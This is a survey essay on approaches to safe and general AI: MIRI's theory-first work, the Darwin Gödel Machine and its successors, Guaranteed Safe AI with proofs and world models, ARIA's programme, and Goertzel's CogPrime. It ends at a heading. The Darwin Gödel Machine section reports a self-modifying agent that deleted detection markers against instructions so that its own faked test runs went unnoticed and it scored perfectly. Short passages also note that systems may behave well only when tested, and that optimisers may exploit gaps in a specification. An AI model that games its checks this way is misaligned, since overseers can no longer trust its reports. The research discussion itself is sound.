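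Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to predict many theorems before anyone proves them, and come to place strong trust in their own reasoning. The method is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but far too slow for practical use. It also doesn't cover how an agent should act on its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the same work, presents it as a first step towards a theory of agents that reason about themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results in which expected-utility maximisers do approve similar successors. Theorists are still working out when an idealised agent can trust a copy of itself, more than twenty years after Schmidhuber's paper.

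### MIRI's case for theory first

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why the institute worked on such abstract problems. Its researchers looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were much simpler. They kept those that mathematicians could already make progress on, that other AI researchers were unlikely to solve, and that people would have to solve before they could safely hand further work to a machine.

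One of Soares's examples is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. With unlimited computing power, AIXI could in principle learn to maximise a score. But AIXI treats each model of the world as a sealed box that outputs observations and rewards, and a diamond-maker has to look inside the model and find the carbon atoms. It must also keep the same goal when it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this even by brute force, and concluded that basic ideas were missing.

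He thought testing was essential but insufficient, and illustrated this with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. In one resulting circuit, the tracks acted as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board would have missed this unless someone had thought to include radio waves in the simulation.

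Soares pointed to chess as evidence that theory can come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had unlimited time, and Deep Blue followed nearly half a century later. Deep Blue could not run Shannon's ideal procedure, but it used the same basic ideas. The analogy is weaker for safety, because a bad chess program only loses games, so its builders could spend decades learning from the losses.

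Jacob Cannell, replying to the post, asked why researchers could not test safety long before a system is superintelligent, for instance on a population of a hundred childlike AGIs. They could keep the safest designs and test them again as the systems grew more capable. He argued that AI resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations, which are too complicated to analyse, and judge them by experiment. He considered experiments the best available evidence, and added that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human generations either.

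Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions. He argued that people who built expert systems from large sets of handwritten rules in the 1970s could also have said that the world was too messy for theory. But Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertain causes and effects mathematically, and Soares said their work replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods took over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks replaced most of the older methods.

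Soares endorsed another commenter's response about early testing, which apparently included the point that a safety result from a small system is useful only if it still holds when the system has more resources. This is the main weakness of Cannell's proposal, because a system might behave well in tests when it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, or when it has realised that people are testing it. But a theory also has to be ready in time. One commenter in 2015 was sure that nobody sincerely expected superintelligence from neural networks soon, a comment that a reader in 2025 called "deeply ironic".

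### MIRI changes course

In 2017 MIRI began another line of research, mostly unpublished, into ways to build AI systems that would be easier to understand than neural networks. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this work had largely failed, and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. It now thought that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of the most advanced systems. The team that had continued the theoretical work left later that year.

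The programme mainly ran out of time; nobody had refuted the theorems. It had only three researchers when Soares wrote his 2015 post, so it is a poor guide to what a large, well-funded effort might have achieved. But MIRI had also said its method could produce far more problems than it had people to study, and it had no measure of how many of them someone would have to solve before building a safe system.

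### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement for a proof. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their machine instead tries a change and measures the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. An archive stores this agent and its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and another language model reads records of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one improvement. The parent then makes that improvement in a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score on a set of programming tasks, even if it scores lower than its parent.

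The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12. The system therefore often returns to weaker agents that it has hardly explored.

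After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ordinary good engineering, such as viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and trying again if the agent had produced no changes or had changed only the tests. A hand-designed open-source agent scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks, so the machine roughly matched human designers. One run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

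Zhang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time. These Polyglot scores are for a sample of tasks, on which the original agent scored 14.0%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

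The archive mattered most, since without it one bad change could spoil everything that followed. The third row is the best test of self-improvement, because it shows a version in which the agent that does the editing never gets better. That version still achieved nearly two thirds of the gain on SWE-bench, so most of the progress did not depend on the machine becoming better at improving itself. The full system scored eleven points higher, which suggests that improving the editor did help, but a full run also cost more than twice as much as a run with a fixed editor.

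The gains transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only slightly more than one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either of two other models. Many of its changes probably compensated for weaknesses in the model it evolved with.

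### When the measure was wrong

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test, and reported results, when it had run nothing. To detect this, they had the software add markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

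One descendant reduced the fault honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing. This happened even though the agents could not see the detector's code, and such cheating was more common when they could.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's goal were the same scoring rule, it could correctly prove that removing the markers raises the score. The Darwin version's advantage in this case was its record of every change, which let people find out what had happened.

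### Successors

The Darwin machine rates an agent mostly by its own score, though an agent that programs well may still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which Schmidhuber helped to develop, rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem behind this choice, that under certain assumptions a system given the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. Nobody can know the true value in advance, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants it has already tested.

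*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives a score of 56.7% for the Huxley machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026. The projects used different language models, and a stronger model raises the score by itself, so these figures don't show that the self-improvement method is getting better.

Other projects change what the system may edit or how it is judged. The Darwin machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents, its archive or its language model. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, and also applies the idea to tasks other than coding. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent and uses its assessment before running the full set of tests. The full tests remain important because a reviewer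 that changes with the agent could become more lenient. AIDE² adopts a change to itself only after an evaluation that is hidden from it. Hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder but does not prevent it, since the marker-removing agent cheated a detector it could not see.

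## Guaranteed Safe AI: proving that a system will not cause harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a proof that a system will do no harm, rather than the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful. At a minimum, it calls for a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper doesn't explain how to build a general system. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as something simpler checks its outputs before they take effect. MIRI's researchers had looked for a theory of the agent, but this proposal mainly needs a theory of the world in which the agent acts, which may be easier to find. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

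Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can give enough confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests also give little evidence of how a system will behave in conditions unlike those tested. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than three times per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test.

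### The three parts

The guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions. Given the present state and an action, it returns the probabilities of what happens next. If nobody knows the probabilities, it can return a set of possible probability distributions, and the guarantee must hold for all of them.

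The specification gives each combination of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this score or a range that must contain it. Developers may use the system only if the result is acceptable, for example if the range lies entirely above 0.999999. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should decide what is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation.

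People are the hardest thing to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be close to an AGI. The proposal is to list everything a person might do, without predicting which of these they will do, and have the verifier check every case. This is safe but can be very restrictive. For example, a car that must avoid a collision whatever a pedestrian does may have to drive very slowly past anyone walking on a narrow pavement.

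Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–5: tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that use the system's internal states |
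| Intermediate | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties. 4: logic in which neural networks define some concepts. 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6–7: a search that would cover every case if it ran for ever. 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
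| Strong | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics. 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety. 7: everything people want, in every context | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Designers can mix levels within one system, using a rigorous model for its sensors and a looser one for its interactions with people. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model, because a proof based on an inaccurate simulator doesn't establish how the system will behave in the real world.

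### An example: an insulin pump

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, but give no numbers. The following example uses invented numbers and is far too simple for medical use.

An AI system chooses insulin doses for someone with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, so the specification requires that it never fall below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The world model makes three claims about the worst case:

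- One unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50.
- Exercise and everything else lower it by at most another 20.
- The sensor reads at most 15 too high.

If a units of insulin are still active in the body and the AI proposes a dose of d units, the lowest level that blood sugar can reach is

reading − 15 − 20 − 50 × (a + d)

The verifier approves the dose only if this is at least 70. With a reading of 180 and one unit still active, it approves up to half a unit. Each approved dose is therefore safe until the next one. Refusing a dose is also safe, because the previous check already covered the insulin in the body. So blood sugar never falls below 70 if it was safe at the start. The proof works for any AI, even one trying to kill the patient with insulin.

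The model and the specification are roughly at level 3, and the proof is short enough for level 10. But a pump that never delivers insulin also meets the specification, and its patient would die of high blood sugar. The designers could add an upper limit on blood sugar, though after a large meal there may be no dose that satisfies both limits. The model could also be wrong. If hard exercise lowers blood sugar by 60 instead of 20, the patient's level can fall to 30, which can be fatal, even though the proof has no errors.

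To guard against this, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use. If blood sugar falls faster than the model allows, a simple backup controller could stop the insulin and sound an alarm. They also give a formula for an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

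(1 − ε)ⁿ

A pump that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only 90%. To reach 99.9%, ε has to be about one in a hundred million, or one error in about 950 years of use. Records from thousands of patients could support that figure for a pump, but no such records exist for a new kind of AI in a new setting.

### seL4 as a yardstick

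The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says it has 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 lines of assembly, a language closer to the machine's own instructions. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is about 200,000 lines long, or 27 lines of proof for every line of code.

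The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. Verifying the kernel itself took about 12 of those. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take 1,600 person-years. This is probably an underestimate, because the effort has tended to grow faster than program size.

The proof shows that the code meets its specification. A later proof extends this to the binary code that the processor runs, so seL4 users do not have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the kernel's assembly code and the 1,200 lines of code that start it. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as specified and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains. The hardware assumption can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attacks on verified systems that exploit the physical properties of their hardware.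 In one, an attacker reads a row of memory so rapidly that bits in the next row change.

In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including the seL4 kernel nonetheless withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. But a kernel has a precisely defined job, and seL4's designers wrote it with the proof in mind. Developers don't write a large neural network line by line, and nobody can specify what each of its billions of numbers should do.

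### Tegmark and Omohundro: let AI write the proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect AI to do most of the work that made seL4 so expensive. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof, and run the program only if the checker accepts the proof. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove a false statement from true axioms. People would still control the specification and the checker.

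They also explain why a machine might be able to find long proofs. If the number of possible proofs doubles with each added symbol, there are about a trillion candidates of 40 symbols. Splitting the task into two halves of 20 symbols leaves about two million to search. Programmers already divide large programs into small parts this way, and they have a reason to think that each part works.

One objection from complexity theory is that some of these problems have no known fast solution. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But chip designers routinely use software to solve NP-complete problems, because the cases they meet are usually much easier than the worst ones. Omohundro makes a similar point about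 Turing's result that no method can analyse every program. Engineers only have to analyse the programs they build, and they can choose ones that are easy to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can verify a large neural network directly. They want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached, and powerful chips to run only such code. They admit that a system may need to reach AGI before it can translate all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They propose having another AI study the network from outside instead.

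Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI in their paper's subtitle. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one world that fits the axioms. They conclude that a powerful enough AI may find that failure and exploit it. This conclusion is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely. For a physical system, the failure may occur only in a world that the axioms allow but that doesn't exist, so the proof may be missing just because the axioms leave out a relevant fact.

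### A proof about a model is not a proof about the world

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees will cover only the software itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

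Dickson thinks that the most serious threats from AI are also the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, for example, would require predicting what a new virus does to people, and he argues that this would mean simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likens demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

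One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because a synthesiser could simply be made unable to produce certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest this, and it seems feasible, but a list of known pathogens gives no protection against a new one designed by an AI. Their examples also include an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

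Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's own model may also be too convoluted for anyone to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

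Omohundro, replying to Dickson, argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Another commenter answered that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They rely on measurements at each level, and nobody who knew only quantum field theory could predict the forms of ice that water makes under pressure. If so, the axioms about materials or living tissue will summarize past experiments and may not hold in new cases.

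Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the proof that came with it, but can't easily check that the machine has the same circuits and nothing hidden added. This is even harder to check for a chatbot on a distant server. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sealed hardware with sensors that erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Someone would still have to inspect the factory, because these protections help only after the device leaves it.

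### Saying what harm is

As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life but leaves a bad scar. On a scale from 0 to 1, this outcome is worth 0.8, and a better operation would have achieved 0.9. The surgeon harmed the patient if the default is perfect health, worth 1, but not if the default is what would have happened without surgery, which is death, worth 0. Whoever sets the default therefore decides most of the moral question.

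Harm to distant systems is difficult to specify even when no moral question arises. Another commenter on Dickson's post thought that proving a program secure against attack was within reach, but asked how anyone could prove that it would never set off an unknown fault in a database elsewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be normal, so the proof would have to describe every system it could reach, including faults that nobody has discovered. A program that sends no messages would avoid this problem, but it would be useless for most purposes.

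Omohundro answered that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. The specification for this can be as narrow as "this device never reveals its key". Proving that is much more realistic than proving that an AGI is harmless, but it guarantees less. A commenter pointed out that an AGI could build its own infrastructure out of sight.

### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has tried to put the framework into practice. Dalrymple designed its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million and began in mid-2024. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and proofs to check the work of other AI systems. Some teams would build the modelling languages and proof checkers. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would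 apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It also dropped the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, because it no longer expected dangerous AI to remain unavailable to the public.

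Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann runs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it. Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as the next demonstration. It would help against attackers whatever AI they used, but the new plan does much less to show that a general system could be safe.

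Results so far are modest. In mid-2026 ARIA highlighted a project on the supply of medicines. The team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses, and was working with companies to build and test products. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for teams to verify security-critical components and for other teams to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

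### What cheaper proofs change

Machines have become much better at formal proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in November 2025, solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learns to split a theorem into smaller goals, much as the two researchers had suggested. If such systems become equally good at proofs about software, a project like seL4 could take weeks instead of years. Programmers could also repeat the proof whenever they changed the code, which matters because most software changes often.

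Proofs that take little effort to produce could also help with neural networks that control physical systems. Ammann gives the example of a network that keeps a power grid stable. Engineers can't predict every possible future of the grid, but they can look for a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid is back to normal, disturbances die out. A second neural network can learn such a function, and checking it is much easier than finding it. The result still depends on a model of the grid, including the size of the disturbances it allows.

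None of this supplies the specification. For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand before AlphaProof began. Mathematicians can usually agree on what a problem means, but the requirements for software are less clear. Suppose someone asks for a program to sort a list and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI could quickly prove that it does. The user also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

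Dalrymple expects proof checkers to make cheating during training harder than ordinary tests do. They do make it harder to cheat on the proof, but they don't detect gaps in the specification. A system that searches hard for the easiest program to prove is quite likely to find such a gap, just as one of the Darwin machine's descendants found that it could remove the markers.

AI can also help to write specifications. It could find cases in which two versions disagree, so that a person can decide which is right. Ammann wants such tools because, as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to review. This review may be slow because missing requirements can be hard to notice. A gap in the specification for a power grid might show up only in a rare storm, and the engineers would have to think of that storm before they could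 specify protection against it.

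## CogPrime and OpenCog: building a plausible design and revising it

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", doubts that anyone can specify safe behaviour precisely. He wants researchers to build a plausible general system first and develop their theory from what they learn. Since 2008, programmers have been building parts of his own design, CogPrime, in an open-source project called OpenCog.

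### A riskier route that might be faster

Goertzel (2007) compared two routes to AGI in a talk. One is to learn how the brain works and reproduce its processes in a machine, though not necessarily in every detail. He thought this was almost bound to succeed eventually, but nobody understood higher-level cognition, and he guessed it would take until about 2040. The other route takes inspiration from cognitive science and uses whatever algorithms suit a computer. It is riskier because the designers may not be clever enough, but they don't have to wait for neuroscientists. He suggested 2020 for this route and admitted that the date might seem arbitrary.

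He thought Novamente, his system at the time, could reach AGI in five years if he found enough money and everything went right. His team had implemented about 40% of it. They had worked on it in their spare time since 2001, and three people had just started on it full-time.

If these dates were right, the gamble was reasonable. A design that failed by 2020 would use up some money and researchers' time, and the brain route would still be twenty years from completion. But this holds only if a bad design fails visibly, so that its builders know when to try another.

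### Whether to build before there is a proof

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, thought that building first was reckless. It had helped to fund the start of OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. By 2010 some of its supporters were telling him that building an AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published. He had found no clear written argument for the institute's view, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

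1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it. This is called a hard takeoff.
4. A hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a design with a proof of safety.

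Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the first premise fairly plausible but disagreed more with the others. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress until then. He had no strong opinion about how a takeoff would end.

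This last answer is a problem for him, because caution can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 30%, and the chance that it kills everyone is 50%. The total risk is then 15%, and few people would board an aeroplane with those odds. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with the institute's director, Goertzel apparently accepted that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value.

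Goertzel's better argument against waiting for a proof is that it may never come. Physicists may revise the laws it depends on, and nobody knows how to state "friendliness" as a mathematical goal. He also expects any system that is generally intelligent on realistic hardware to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. Waiting also does harm, since people are dying of diseases that an AGI might help to cure.

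His alternative is to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers would then develop a theory from the results, and humanity would use it to decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But in the same essay Goertzel says that humanity will not voluntarily stop technological progress. If so, a pause will be even less likely once companies have working early systems to sell.

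### The parts of CogPrime

Goertzel (2012) argues in *CogPrime Overview* that AI had not reached general intelligence because no single algorithm is enough and nobody had combined several in the right way. The parts of a brain evolved together and depend on one another, like the organs of a body. He calls the missing ingredient "cognitive synergy", meaning that each method helps the others when they get stuck.

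The methods share a memory called the AtomSpace, a graph of nodes, such as "cat" and "mouse", and links, such as the statement that cats eat mice. A link can join several nodes, or other links. Each item has a truth value, which combines a probability with the amount of evidence behind it. It also has two importance values, one for how much processing it should get now and one for whether it is worth keeping in memory. The system stores procedures as small programs and runs a physics simulator to replay events or model hypothetical ones.

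| Method | What it does | Why it gets stuck | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts | Too many possible chains of inference | Importance values, patterns in earlier inferences, rules that MOSES finds |
| MOSES | Evolves programs by varying the most successful ones | The number of possible programs grows very fast with their length | Analogies that PLN draws with earlier problems |
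| Economic attention allocation (ECAN) | Shares out importance like money and passes it along links | Learns only simple associations by itself | The other methods, which show what is useful together |
| Pattern mining | Looks for combinations that recur | Its searches are crude | Hints from MOSES about what to combine |

If PLN could take any of 20 steps at each point, it would have to consider about 26 billion chains of eight steps. If importance values narrow the choice to three steps each time, only 6,561 chains remain. However, if the right step survives each narrowing 90% of the time, the right chain of eight has only a 43% chance of surviving, so the importance values have to be very reliable.

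Goertzel gives the example of a robot in a preschool that wants to know whether a new playmate, Bob, will visit regularly:

1. PLN lists the rules and facts that might give an answer and estimates how promising each one is, based on similar inferences in the past.
2. None looks promising, so PLN passes the problem to MOSES, with a list of people who became regular visitors and a list of people who did not.
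3. MOSES searches for a program that tells the two groups apart. It might discover that older men in ties tend not to come back.
4. The system converts this into a logical rule for PLN. If Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, PLN can reason that a tuxedo is similar to a tie and conclude that he probably won't become a regular.

Passing on the problem saves time only if

c₁ + t₂ + c₂ < t₁

where t₁ is the time PLN would need to solve the problem alone, t₂ is the time MOSES needs, and c₁ and c₂ are the times it takes to convert the problem and the answer. Goertzel acknowledges that conversion can be expensive. In 2012 he had no theorems about these synergies and had seen them only in simple cases. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) later put the idea into mathematical form, but that doesn't show that PLN and MOSES actually help each other on hard problems.

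### Building something new out of blocks

To show how the parts would work together, Goertzel imagines a teacher who asks a finished CogPrime system to build something out of blocks that she has not seen before. The system chooses its actions using rules of the form

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

which means that if a certain context holds, carrying out a certain procedure will achieve the goal with some probability. The context here is playing with blocks, and the goal is to please the teacher. The system has to find the procedure.

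The language software first translates the request into nodes and links. ECAN then gives importance to the goal of pleasing the teacher, and some of that importance spreads to memories of blocks and of structures that people liked. The system has learned from its records that new concepts often surprise people, so it gives more processing time to a method that blends old concepts. Most of the blends are useless, but one combines a car with a man.

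The system now needs a way to build a "car man". MOSES searches for a procedure for making an arm out of blocks. PLN predicts that a tall, thin structure may fall over, and the simulator tests some designs before the system touches any real blocks. The first attempts fail, so the system takes them apart. Their importance drops sharply, though the system may keep them in memory. When it finishes a figure with four wheels, a torso, arms and a head, it asks the teacher whether she likes it. She calls the figure beautiful and asks what it is. The system answers that it is a car man, and her praise strengthens the links and procedures that led to the figure.

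This was only a thought experiment. Goertzel wrote that AGI researchers were still struggling with creative play of this kind, which children and even apes manage easily. But he believed a system capable of it would have all the basic components of an adult mind and not be very far from adult intelligence.

### What can a half-built system show?

The blocks task involves almost every part of CogPrime. Goertzel says this makes the design hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it is built and working together. Testing PLN or MOSES alone gives little evidence about whether the whole system would think.

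Suppose an observer gives the design a 10% chance of being right, and expects these results on some demanding test:

| | Half-built system passes | Complete system passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design is right | 5% | 60% |
| The design is wrong | 1% | 1% |

If the half-built system fails, the observer should lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. If the complete system fails, the estimate should fall to 4.3%, and if it passes, the estimate should rise to 87%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever half-built systems nearly always fail. Good designs can therefore survive years of poor results, as they should, but bad designs can survive them too.

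Goertzel says researchers should adjust the design as experimental results come in, but results like these do little to show what to adjust.

To measure progress, Goertzel lists 14 areas of competence for a childlike robot, from perception and memory to counting and social play, with example tasks for each. A system that does well in half of the areas would have made very substantial progress, and one that does well in 90% would be close to the goal. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel co-wrote, proposes seven scenarios as milestones. Such lists help most if abilities develop one at a time. If abilities depend on synergy across the whole system, a good design might score close to zero for years and then improve in many areas at once. Goertzel also doubts that any objective test of partial progress could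 both convince sceptics and be impossible to cheat with a system built for the test. He thinks his team can judge its own progress without such a test, but outsiders deciding whether to fund the work can't rely on the team's judgment.

A better test doesn't need the whole system. Much of the claimed synergy is between pairs of methods, such as MOSES helping PLN. Researchers could give PLN a set of hard problems, first alone and then with MOSES, using the same total computing time. If the combination solved no more problems than PLN alone, and other pairs gave similar results, that would be strong evidence against the central idea. Success would be only modest evidence for the full design, but researchers could get it much sooner than they could build the whole system.

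Goertzel's theory of synergy also makes his safety plan harder to carry out. In 2010 he expected gradual progress, which would give people time to study early systems. But if general intelligence appears only when the last parts are in place, there may be few informative early systems. In 2012 he added that a human-level CogPrime could probably learn to make profound changes to itself fairly soon after reaching that level.

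### Soar after four decades

Soar, an older cognitive architecture, avoids part of this problem. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, and researchers are still revising it. At first, all its long-term knowledge was in if–then rules. The rules propose actions, and a fixed procedure picks one. If the rules propose nothing, or several actions with no reason to prefer any of them, Soar reaches an impasse and treats the choice itself as a smaller problem to solve. When it finds an answer, it stores a new rule to avoid the same impasse in future. Early Soar used this same method at every level, whereas CogPrime would call on a different method at this point.

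Even a small Soar program is a complete agent that perceives, decides and acts, so its developers could test the whole cycle from early on. In 1997, Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise. The developers had hoped that rules and one way of learning new ones would be enough, but by 2008 they had added separate memories for facts and events, a form of mental imagery, and learning from rewards. These additions are some evidence for Goertzel's view that different kinds of knowledge need different methods. He prefers CogPrime partly because its logic handles uncertainty directly, whereas a Soar programmer has to add uncertainty as one more piece of information.

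Soar shows that people can keep improving an architecture for decades if every version works. But it still depends heavily on people to supply the knowledge for each job, and it is not close to general intelligence. Each failure helped Soar's developers decide what to add next, but did not show how much was still missing.

### What OpenCog delivered

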